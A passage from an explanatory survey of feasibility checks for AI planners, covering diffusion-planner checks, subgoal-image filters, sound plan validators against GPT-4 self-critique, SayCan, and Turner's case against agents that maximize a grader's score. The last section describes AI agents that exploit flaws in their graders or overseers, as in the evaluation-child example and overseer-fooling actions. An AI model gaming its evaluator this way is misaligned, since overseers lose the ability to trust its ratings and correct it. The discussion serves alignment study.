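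The table gives scores for the same planner with and without the check. In block stacking, a score of 100 means completing the task. The other scores are on a standard scale that can exceed 100.

| Simulated task | Diffuser alone | With gap guidance | With guidance and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, fixed goal | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Large maze, random goals | 141.2 | 148.3 | 150.9 |
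| Stacking blocks as high as possible | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Stacking blocks in a given order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Running, hopping and walking (average of nine) | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

In smaller mazes, gap guidance changed the scores by at most 2 points. This fits the explanation, since larger mazes have more walls for a plan to cross. The average gain on the nine running, hopping and walking tasks is less convincing, because four scores fell slightly and nearly all the gain came from three tasks. When Lu and colleagues reran Diffuser on the same tasks, it averaged 77.5, which would reduce gap guidance's gain from 5.9 points to 3.7.

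The most useful comparison for isolating the check's effect replaced the gap with other measures of plan quality. In the large maze with a fixed goal, gap guidance scored 135.4. Guidance from a network trained to tell generated trajectories from recorded ones scored 127.0, and two measures based on similarity to recorded data scored 126.9 and 128.9. Adding a second signal therefore does not by itself explain the improvement.

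The restoration gap measures how typical a plan is, not quite whether the agent can execute it. Suppose most recorded journeys went through a doorway, and the door is now closed. If the plan lists only the agent's positions, restoration will leave a smooth trajectory through the doorway almost unchanged, so its gap will be small. A feasible route that few recorded journeys took may get a large gap. *DDAT* likewise argues that guidance from the restoration gap does not guarantee that a plan obeys the robot's dynamics.

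Newer methods have reduced the work the check requires. LoMAP (2025), from two of the same researchers, needs no gap predictor and moves unfinished plans towards nearby recorded trajectories. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) deals with long plans that a diffusion model assembles from short, overlapping segments. If one segment passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, averaging them where they overlap can produce a path straight through the obstacle. In a giant maze with a four-legged robot, only 15 to 60 per cent of the plans from an earlier planner, CompDiffuser, avoided the walls, depending on the task.

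Their method adds noise to a plan and estimates the restored version in a single step. The planner can directly compute how to reduce the difference between the plan and its restored version, so it doesn't need a gap predictor. A second term penalizes neighbouring segments that don't match where they overlap. In simulated movement and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded more often than earlier planners that join segments, and it ran about ten times faster than those that search through many candidates. The researchers show that reducing the restoration error tends to make a plan more probable under the diffusion model, so the check still measures typicality and could approve a plan that goes through the closed door.

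### Comparing each step with learned dynamics

Lu and colleagues leave the diffusion planner unchanged and test its finished plans with a separate model of each action's effects. They call the method self-supervised action gating with energies (SAGE).

SAGE trains two networks on recorded data. The first, an encoder, compresses each state into 256 numbers. It learns by predicting the compressed form of later states from a short, partly hidden stretch of earlier ones. The second network, f, takes a compressed state z and an action a and predicts the next compressed state. Training also pairs states with the wrong actions and penalizes f if its predictions remain accurate, which stops f from ignoring the action. Neither network needs rewards or examples of infeasible plans.

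The *energy* of a plan is the average difference between the states in the plan and the states that f predicts, over the first K steps:

E = (1/K) · Σ |f(z_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}|

The sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1. Lu and colleagues use K = 10 for plans of 32 steps. The planner generates 50 plans, discards the 20 per cent with the highest energy, and picks the remaining plan with the largest

J − λE

where J is DV's value score and λ is 0.1.

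The formula resembles the uncertainty penalty of Yu and colleagues, r − λu, but u is high when a model is uncertain about what will follow, whereas the energy E is high when the model predicts something other than the plan's next state. If f has learned that agents never lose a sword, a plan in which the sword disappears gets a high energy, and the test works better the more certain f is. It works only because a different network generates the plan. If f had generated it, every state would match f's prediction and the energy would be zero.

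Both parts of the rule can still let an infeasible plan through. In the invented example, the plan through the wall was worth 0.60 and the plan around it 0.21, so with λ at 0.1 the penalty reverses their order only if the plan through the wall has an energy more than about 3.8 higher. Discarding the ten plans with the highest energy would remove all five that cross the wall, provided the energies rank them correctly. If 15 plans crossed the wall, at least five of them would remain. If no plans crossed it, the planner would discard ten feasible ones.

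*Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a stricter rule for walking robots. The planner picks the best-scoring plan that meets every feasibility condition, even if an infeasible plan scores better. If no plan meets them all, it picks the one with the smallest violation. This rule depends on reliably telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

Lu and colleagues tested SAGE on 18 simulated tasks, with 500 episodes each. Both columns use the same plan generator and the same value scores, so the difference between them shows the effect of the check.

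| Tasks | DV, value alone | DV with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking (9) | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen (2) | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes (4) | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Point moving through mazes (3) | 161.6 | 163.1 |

The average gain over all 18 tasks was 2.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 2.8. This interval covers variation between test episodes but not between training runs. The gain in the point mazes could be due to chance, and Lu and colleagues suggest that two of the three mazes were too easy to leave much room for improvement. The check increased planning time by about 7 per cent.

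These are modest gains over a strong planner, and they shrank when the check was too strict. Discarding too many plans removed valuable ones, and a large λ favoured plans that were easy to predict over plans that earned more reward. Checking 20 or more steps could also lower performance, because f's prediction errors added up. When the planner kept every candidate, performance moved back towards DV's.

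In a separate test, Lu and colleagues checked whether energy detects impossible steps. They shuffled the actions within short stretches of recorded episodes, so that the actions no longer matched the states. When they compared an altered step with an unaltered one, the altered step had the higher energy between 94 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task. Simpler models did almost as well at a similar test in the point mazes but much worse in the kitchen.

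This test is easier than the planner's real problem in one respect. It pairs real states with wrong actions, whereas a faulty plan contains invented states and the actions that the inverse dynamics model finds to fit them best. *DDAT* warns that a learned inverse dynamics model can differ from the true one and let infeasible trajectories through. Lu and colleagues provide closer evidence from a point maze, where they raised the number of candidates to 500. Choosing by value alone could select paths through walls, and SAGE suppressed those paths while keeping a variety of routes. The paper shows this in a figure but does not count the failures.

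SAGE can miss an impossible step that comes after the first ten. The agent will plan again before it reaches that step, so it may catch the problem later, but by then it may have done something it can't undo. SAGE can also miss the closed door. If the state doesn't include the door, and agents in the doorway move forward when they try to in the recorded data, f will predict that the agent gets through.

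The mazes in these experiments had the same walls in training and testing, so the networks could learn where the walls were from the recorded routes. On a new map, a planner needs another source for that information. *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026) gives a diffusion planner data on the shape and distance of nearby obstacles as it generates the plan. On cluttered maps absent from its training data, it succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent for the best of the other diffusion planners. This improves the generator rather than adding a check, but a check would need the same information to recognize the closed door.

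### Filtering pictures of subgoals

Some robots receive their subgoals as generated pictures. *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot model, uses them because a picture can specify details that an instruction leaves out, such as how to grasp a handle. A single picture doesn't show the steps that lead to it, so those steps can't be checked against learned dynamics.

*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to two existing robot systems, SuSIE and UniPi. SuSIE edits the current camera image to show what the scene should look like 20 steps later, and a lower-level policy tries to reach that state. UniPi generates a short video, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions between its frames. Both systems sometimes generate images that look realistic but are physically impossible or do not help with the task.

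The filter is a classifier, f(s, g, l), that estimates the probability that going from the current image s to the subgoal image g makes progress on the instruction l. Its positive examples come from successful recordings, with g taken 16 to 24 steps after s. Hatch and colleagues make negative examples by swapping in the wrong instruction, swapping in an unrelated subgoal image, or reversing the order of the two images. The loss is −log f for a positive example and −log(1 − f) for a negative one. In use, the system generates four or eight subgoals and picks the one with the highest f.

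The second part of the method makes the networks more robust to flaws in generated images. Developers often train robots on images with random changes to cropping and colour, applying the same changes to the current image and the goal image. Hatch and colleagues apply different changes to each, so the policy and the classifier learn to work with pairs of images that don't quite match, such as when one comes from a camera and the other from a generator.

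Both parts were tested on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm gets five instructions in a row. The table shows the average number of instructions it completed in sequence, in a setting with colours, shapes and positions it had not seen in training.

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| Filter only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Separate image changes only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
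| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

The filter provided most of the improvement for UniPi. For SuSIE, it did almost nothing by itself but added 0.18 once the policy could handle imperfect pictures. SuSIE's main weakness was therefore that its policy misread the pictures, and picking a better subgoal doesn't help much if the robot can't follow it. The filter also had to handle imperfect pictures. When Hatch and colleagues omitted the separate image changes only from the classifier's training, the combined result fell from 3.69 to 3.56.

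On a real robot arm, the two parts together raised SuSIE's successes from 65 to 84 out of 120 attempts, across four tasks with unfamiliar objects and scenes. OpenVLA, a large robot model that doesn't use subgoal pictures, succeeded 74 times. These trials did not test the filter separately, so they don't show how much it contributed outside simulation.

The classifier learns to judge progress, which again combines a target's worth with its feasibility. When a recording shows the robot closing a drawer, the reversed pair shows the drawer opening, and training treats that pair as a failure to make progress, even though the robot may be able to open the drawer. All the negative examples also use real images, so the classifier never trains on an impossible scene from the generator. A convincing picture of the finished task could therefore get a high score even if the robot has no way to reach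 the state it shows.

Hatch and colleagues show a different mistake, in which the classifier favoured a feasible but wrong target. For the instruction to put a banana in a drawer, it preferred a picture of the robot placing the banana in a bowl. The robot reached that position, and later subgoals sent it back towards the drawer. As future work, Hatch and colleagues suggest filtering subgoals by whether the lower-level policy can reach them, using a value function trained for that policy. This filter would be similar to the feasibility evaluator of Zhao and colleagues.

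Visual similarity can cause errors in other planners too. *Extracting Visual Plans from Unlabeled Videos via Symbolic Guidance* (2025) counts a sequence of subgoal images as meaningful only if the robot could physically get from each state shown to the next. GSR, one of the methods it compares, produced meaningful plans every time for single tasks but only 57 per cent of the time for several tasks in a row, often because it connected states that merely looked alike.

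Another approach is to reject impossible requests before generating any images. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) gives a vision-language model the instruction and the starting image, and asks whether the task is feasible and safe. The model rejected 86.84 per cent of the benchmark's counterfactual requests, but that figure does not show how many feasible requests it would reject. Because the check runs before generation, it also cannot catch a generator that draws an unreachable scene for a reasonable request.

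Two recent methods include the robot's actions when checking a plan. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) starts with a generated video and searches for a nearby trajectory that is feasible according to a world model. In simulated navigation and manipulation, this worked better than inferring actions from the video with an inverse dynamics model, especially on long tasks. *PILOT* (2026) uses generated video frames as subgoals and a separate world model to assess which actions are feasible, but acknowledges that the subgoals can still be unreachable or badly timed.

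## The case for verifiers that are not learned, in planning with language models

A learned verifier can endorse an infeasible plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue for a verifier that follows written rules instead. A language model such as GPT-4 proposes a plan, and a *sound* verifier, which never approves an invalid plan, decides whether the agent may use it.

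Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models are good at suggesting plans because the models have absorbed so much writing about how to do things. But they think the models recall something similar to a plan instead of working out what each action changes. Other researchers hoped that a model could still catch its own mistakes, since checking a solution usually takes less computation than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this difference is irrelevant to a system that recalls answers instead of computing them.

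### Finding an illegal move

Planning researchers commonly describe tasks in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A state is a list of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false.

In Blocksworld, the usual test, a hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, blocks A and B are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to put A on B, and a language model proposes three moves.

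| Move | Preconditions | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lift C off A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | Legal: the hand now holds C, and nothing is on A |
| 2. Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | Illegal: the hand is not empty |
| 3. Put A on B | The hand holds A, nothing is on B | Not reached |

The plan looks sensible because C has to come off A first. The validator finds the fault by updating its list of facts after each move and checking the next move's preconditions against it. Move 2 would leave the hand holding two blocks, which is impossible in Blocksworld, just as a board with no agent is impossible in the sword-and-shield game. If the model adds a move that puts C on the table, all four moves are legal and the plan reaches the goal.

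*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a validator that checks whether every line is a properly written action, whether each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce, and whether the goal holds after the last action. VAL, the standard validator, also reports the first illegal action and the preconditions it violates. Both programs test the plan directly instead of estimating its quality, so they reject an invalid plan even if it resembles a valid one.

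### The LLM-Modulo loop

In LLM-Modulo, a design by Kambhampati and colleagues, the language model reads the problem and guesses a plan. Translators, which may also be language models, rewrite the plan in the format that each checker, or *critic*, needs. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether it respects preconditions, deadlines and budgets. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models because the guarantee of correctness does not depend on them.

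If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the language model tries again. A criticism may be just "try again", a list of every error, or a suggestion for part of a better plan. People help write the formal model once for each kind of task and clarify the goal once for each problem. They take no part in the loop, because a person who kept prompting the language model until the plan looked right might be supplying the answer.

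The critics guarantee soundness, but the system can find only plans that the language model proposes. With VAL as the critic, the system solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70 per cent of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. In a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts, it solved only about 10 per cent, because the language model rarely proposed a workable plan. The loop also improved results about sixfold on a travel-planning test where the best earlier method scored 0.7 per cent with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

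A conventional planner can solve Blocksworld without a language model, often with far less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this, and intend the loop for problems that don't fit any planner's formal language, where separate critics can each check the part they cover.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

The early evidence for this division of labour came from experiments that replaced the validator with a language model. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether it was valid. If it judged the plan invalid, GPT-4 tried again using its own feedback, up to 15 times. The final plan was valid for 55 problems, compared with 40 for a single attempt and 88 when VAL checked the plans.

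GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84 per cent. That figure exaggerates how lenient it was, because the loop normally stops when GPT-4 approves a plan, so the count leaves out most of the invalid plans it rejected. Problems took 3.48 attempts on average, or about 350 plans in all. If nearly all the plans GPT-4 rejected were invalid, it approved about 13 per cent of all invalid plans.

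Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 as a verifier on a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans. It approved 64 of 345 invalid plans (19 per cent) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15 per cent). They also ran the full loop on 100 problems of each of four kinds, including the renamed Blocksworld, an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

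| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Sound verifier that names the first error | Sound verifier, 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4's main fault as a verifier of graph colourings was rejecting correct ones. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and later attempts were often worse than the ones it had rejected.

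The last column shows the results of asking the same question without feedback, up to 15 times, until the verifier accepted an answer. Since this worked about as well as feedback in several cases, Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a sound verifier. Blocksworld is an exception, with success rising from 60 per cent when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong to 87 per cent when it named the first error. Extra guesses also have limits. If every guess had a 40 per cent chance of being valid on every problem, 15 guesses would almost always include a valid plan. The actual success rate was 68 per cent, which means that GPT-4 kept failing on the same problems.

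### The arithmetic of false approval

A judge that approves one invalid plan in five may sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on how many of the proposals are valid to begin with. Let v be the share of proposals that are valid, p the share of valid plans that the judge approves, and f the share of invalid plans that it approves. The share of approved plans that are valid is

v·p / (v·p + (1 − v)·f)

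Suppose 20 per cent of proposals are valid, and the judge approves 90 per cent of the valid ones and 20 per cent of the invalid ones. Out of 100 proposals, it approves 18 valid plans and 16 invalid ones, so only 53 per cent of the approved plans are valid. The table keeps p at 90 per cent and varies the other two numbers.

| Valid proposals | f = 20% | f = 2% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 92% | 98% |
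| 2% | 8% | 48% | 79% |

A judge's approvals become less reliable on harder problems, even if its error rates stay the same, because fewer of the proposals it sees are valid. An agent designer who measures a judge on easy problems, where many proposals are valid, will trust it too much on hard ones. The optimizer's curse is similar, since in both cases a search through mostly bad options finds ones that the evaluator mistakenly rates as good.

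If the attempts are independent, retrying until the evaluator approves a plan does not make the approved plan more likely to be valid, so the table also gives the probability that a loop stopping at the first approval returns a valid plan. With 2 per cent of proposals valid and f at 20 per cent, the loop stops after about five proposals on average and returns an invalid plan 92 per cent of the time. With a sound verifier that accepts every valid plan, the loop would need about 50 proposals on average but would always return a valid plan.

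### What newer models have changed

Language models have become much better judges of plans. In *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions about planning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 52.5 per cent on validating plans, its hardest task. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two models could classify plans from PlanBench, an established test set, as valid or invalid. GPT-4o was right 80.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 99.6 per cent. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 approved about 0.5 per cent of the invalid plans, the rate in the last column of the table above. But PlanBench is easy by current standards, with at most five blocks in its Blocksworld problems.

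The prompt matters as well as the model. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models from 2024. Their prompt includes the formal rules and tells the model to look up and verify the preconditions of each action in turn and write out the resulting state, so the model carries out the validator's procedure in text. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique with this prompt raised success from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent with a majority vote over five judgments. Feedback from VAL gave 91.5 per cent.

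The researchers then removed parts of the prompt, using a validation set with up to seven blocks where a single attempt succeeded about 56 per cent of the time. The full instructions raised the success rate to 79.5 per cent. It was 74.4 without the formal rules, 64.0 without the numbered steps as well, and 57.5 without the instruction to verify each action. Some of the poor results from 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect prompts that let the model judge a plan without checking each action. False approvals were still the most common error, and the gap to VAL was wider on the larger problems, where the success rate on the test set was 92.7 per cent with VAL's feedback and 79.5 with the model's own.

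Language models have also become better at proposing plans. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per problem. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

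The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for the strongest models, at least when they get a full formal description of the problem. The case for a verifier doesn't depend on that claim. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded the invalid ones, which left Gemini 3.1 Pro with no valid plan for 115 problems. A user without a validator would have to find the bad plans some other way. Better proposals also make any judge more reliable, as the table shows, so a sound verifier is now most needed on problems near the limit of what the models can solve.

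Checking a given plan is also easier than deciding whether a target can be reached. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions to open models from three families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is legal, what it changes and whether a plan works, but made little difference to answers about which facts or actions are reachable. Frontier models are much larger and might do better, but the result suggests that a model can become good at judging plans and still be poor at judging infeasible targets.

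Older models were poor at recognizing infeasible goals. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among fifty. One kind removed the only truck from the city where a package had to go. Across various prompts and agent designs, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions recognized that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they were biased towards treating tasks as solvable. The study used models that do not produce long reasoning, so newer ones may behave differently.

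Some of these agents acted one step at a time, and an illegal action ended the attempt. On solvable tasks, this happened in 67 per cent of attempts without a critic and 66 per cent when the same model also acted as a critic, reviewing each action in advance. The critic had only the information available to the acting model and could not inspect the state independently. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a sound validator that blocks illegal actions before the agent takes them, though they did not test whether agents would then recover.

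A validator can't prove that a goal is infeasible. If the goal is to move a package without a truck, the validator will correctly reject every plan, and the LLM-Modulo loop will run until it reaches its limit. But the loop could also reach its limit because the language model missed a plan that exists. Proving infeasibility requires a planner that can rule out every possible sequence of actions, which is practical only in small or well-structured problems.

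### SayCan's learned veto

Robots often work in places that nobody has described in PDDL. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, a Google robot system that uses a learned estimate instead of a formal check. For each skill the robot has already practised, a language model estimates how useful it would be as the next step, and a value function estimates how likely it is to succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and carries out the skill with the highest product.

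In an invented example, someone asks the robot to bring a sponge, and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Language model's score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model ranks picking up the sponge highest. This action fits the request but is impossible at that moment. Its low chance of success rules it out, so the robot looks for a sponge instead.

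The veto depends on an accurate estimate. If the robot sees a yellow cloth and the value function gives a 50 per cent chance of picking up the sponge, the product rises to 0.30 and the robot tries the impossible step. Any estimate above 0.45 would have the same effect. Kambhampati and colleagues cite SayCan as a system that filters a language model's suggestions with a simulator, which makes it sound closer to their own proposal than it is. Its value functions are learned, so they belong with the feasibility evaluators of Zhao and colleagues. They also judge one skill at a time from the current state, so a robot might choose a skill that works now but prevents a later step. A validator would find this mistake by checking the whole plan.

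SayCan gains coverage because the robot can score any skill it has practised in any room its camera can see, without anyone listing the facts about that room.

### Who writes the formal model

The main objection to sound verifiers is that most real tasks have no correct formal model. Bohnet and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a perfect verifier is available for most planning tasks of interest. Even where a model exists, a validator is sound only with respect to that model. The rules of Blocksworld don't include weight, for example, so VAL would approve an infeasible plan in which a real robot arm has to pick up a block that is too heavy for it.

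*OSReward* (2026) tested eight learned judges on tasks on an ordinary computer, where no formal model is available. The judges looked at screenshots of finished attempts and decided whether the agent had succeeded. False approvals made up 88 per cent of their errors. They approved 37 per cent of failed attempts longer than 16 steps, compared with 20 per cent of shorter ones, partly because the last few screenshots can't confirm everything the agent did earlier. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) found a similar result for household plans. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reported an error, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time, but it missed about a third of the errors.

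Kambhampati and colleagues reply to the objection by proposing partial critics. A travel plan has no complete formal model, but a short program can still add up the prices and compare the total with the budget. Each critic guarantees only its own part, so an approved plan may still be infeasible for a reason that nobody thought to check. They also propose using simulators as critics, although they point out that someone has to write the simulator.

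Their other reply is that a language model can draft the formal model, and an expert can correct it before any planning starts. Correcting a wrong precondition once fixes it for every later plan, whereas a learned judge may repeat a mistake each time. The expert also has a limited number of actions to check, however many plans the system later produces.

Recent attempts at the drafting step have had mixed results. *PDDLCoder* (2026) has a language model write PDDL, examine the resulting plans, and repair its own errors. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, this produced executable plans for 89.6 per cent of problems. Some other models rarely wrote syntactically correct PDDL, and one often missed faults in the plans. Because a language model supplies the feedback, the repair loop again depends on a learned judge.

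The way a language model drafts a formal planning model can affect whether a planner can solve it. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) tested language models on formalizing the search for reactions that would produce a given molecule. When they worked in stages, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 produced formal models that a planner could solve every time. When they had to translate the chemical notation directly into PDDL, every language model failed every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the separate parts correctly but failed even in stages because small errors added up.

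Ramani and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-5 to check plans: translating them into formal models and judging them directly. In their main experiment, GPT-5 translated each plan and its goal into a formal model, which a conventional program then checked. About 7 per cent of the translations were unusable. On the rest, the verdict was right 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. Some of the formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Using an unreviewed formal model therefore made the verdict less accurate on these small problems, even though the checking program was sound. No expert corrected the drafts in this experiment, whereas the proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues relies on that correction to make the model trustworthy.

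## The case against agents that maximize an evaluator's score

The remedies described so far improve the score or add a check, but the agent still searches for whatever scores well. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), argued in 2022 that building such an agent is the mistake. If its purpose is to find highly rated plans, a plan that fools the rater serves that purpose as well as a good plan does. Turner used thought experiments about agents far more capable than grid-world players and simulated robots.

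### An actor that wants high grades

Turner criticizes a design in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* rates them, much as a generator proposes targets and an evaluator scores them. He calls it *grader optimization* when the actor's main or only aim is to raise the grade.

Suppose designers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train an actor to find the plans with the highest estimates. Even if the training works perfectly, the actor is trying to find plans with high estimates, not to make diamonds. It can get a high estimate by making a lot of diamonds or by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and it will exploit the flaw whenever that yields a higher estimate.

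The number of possible plans makes such flaws hard to rule out. An agent with b possible actions at each of T steps has b^T possible plans. With the four moves of SwordShieldMonster, that is about a trillion plans of 20 steps and about 10⁷⁷ for a full episode of 128. No planner could grade them all, but a capable actor wouldn't need to. It could work out how the grader operates and construct a plan that exploits it. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are his own judgments, and he offers no measurement or proof for them.

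He also notes that a grader for a simple goal, such as planting flowers or petting dogs, seems as open to exploitation as a grader for everything people value, which suggests to him that the fault lies in the design and not in the goal. In one of his examples involving infeasible outcomes, a grader uses a world model to predict the state of the world 100 years after a plan begins, and counts the diamonds in it. A search over all plans may then pick a plan because the model is badly wrong about it, and the predicted diamonds will never exist.

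### Two children

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She can give the child one of two motives. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, so he imagines how she would rate each plan and picks the highest-rated one.

At first the two behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices his mother's crush on the gym teacher, which makes her overrate plans that keep him near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. Once he is clever enough to study his mental model of her in detail, he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, gets a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could discover the same trick but would have no reason to use it, because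 scribbling symbols isn't hard work.

Words like "care" and "want" can mislead when applied to a machine. Charles Foster, who defended much of Turner's case in the online discussion that followed, defines them mechanically, so that an agent cares about whatever its decisions ultimately depend on. His example is CoinRun, a video game with a coin to collect. An agent trained on the game whose decisions depend on where the coin is will still go to the coin after someone moves it, but one whose decisions depend on the distance to the right-hand corner won't. The two agents can behave identically throughout training, as the two children did at first.

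### What Turner does not reject

Turner does not object to planning. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun has graded five plans. He is not a grader optimizer, because he wants a good day and uses the grades to get one. He would be a grader optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

Turner also accepts grading during training. Designers might reward an agent each time it touches a diamond, which would change the agent's network without necessarily making the agent pursue reward. Foster's example is an agent trained to do a backflip by having people rate its attempts. He says the ratings instil the goal of doing a backflip, and the trained agent doesn't need to predict what rating it would get.

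After a reader objected that his argument proved too much, Turner conceded a further exception. A grader that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to every other is safe to maximize, because it makes no judgment that a plan could exploit. His claim is about agents that have to find plans their designers could not have specified. VAL, the plan validator, is a harder case for him, since it accepts plans that nobody has listed and no invalid plan can pass under its formal rules. Turner grants that graders robust to every input exist in principle, but he doubts that anyone will find one for real-world plans.

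### Milder ways of using the grade

An agent could use a grader without taking the top-rated plan. Turner considers several rules for doing this and thinks none of them fixes the design.

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose grade passes a threshold. Turner replies with a counting argument that most of the plans that pass may still be bad. Suppose a trick and an honest route both guarantee the top grade once completed, whatever the agent does afterwards. If plans last T steps and the agent has b actions at each step, b^(T − k) plans begin with a trick that takes k steps. With four actions per step, about a million (4¹⁰) times as many plans begin with the trick as with an honest route ten steps longer, so an agent choosing at random among top-rated plans would nearly always choose the trick.

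A *quantilizer* draws plans from some base distribution, such as past human behaviour, and picks at random from the best-rated fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one base plan in a million fools the grader and q is 1 per cent, the agent picks such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Turner asks which base distribution would contain enough good plans for this to work, and doubts that a uniform one over all plans would. For robots, recorded behaviour is a natural candidate, and the bank of recorded macro-actions that Caselli and colleagues built could serve this purpose. Their planner still searches near that bank for the best score, though, so the 1/q limit doesn't apply to it.

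Another participant in the discussion suggested sampling plans with probability proportional to e^(score/t), where a larger t makes the choice more random. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, replied that this changes little when one score is far ahead. In the sword-and-shield example, the closed-off state scored 0.77 and the feasible walk 0.25. An agent choosing between them would pick the closed-off state 99 per cent of the time with t at 0.1, and 74 per cent of the time with t at 0.5. The higher t would also lead it to make more bad choices among feasible targets.

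*Approval-directed agents* are a more serious alternative. At each step, such an agent takes the action that it predicts its overseer would rate highest. According to the original proposal, if an agent is cleverer than its overseer expected, the only problem is that it can't use all its cleverness, and experiments could fix that. Turner agrees that the danger is small if the agent chooses from a short list, such as four moves, because the overseer then has to rate only four options at a time. But if one action is to write three paragraphs of English, with perhaps 300 words and at least ten plausible choices for each, there are at least 10³⁰⁰ possible actions. He expects a smart agent to find some that fool the overseer.

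A short list prevents elaborate tricks, but it doesn't make the ratings accurate. An overseer who believed the closed-off state was one step away would approve the step towards it.

### Values that steer the search

Turner's alternative starts from how he thinks people value things. He describes a liking for candy as a *shard*, a large bundle of small learned rules. One rule might make getting candy a subgoal when the person is hungry and a plan could lead to some. The person would still like candy if they lost a few of these rules or if some of the rules' thresholds shifted. The rules affect which plans the person thinks of and pursues, but nothing in the person searches for the input that would make the candy rules respond most strongly.

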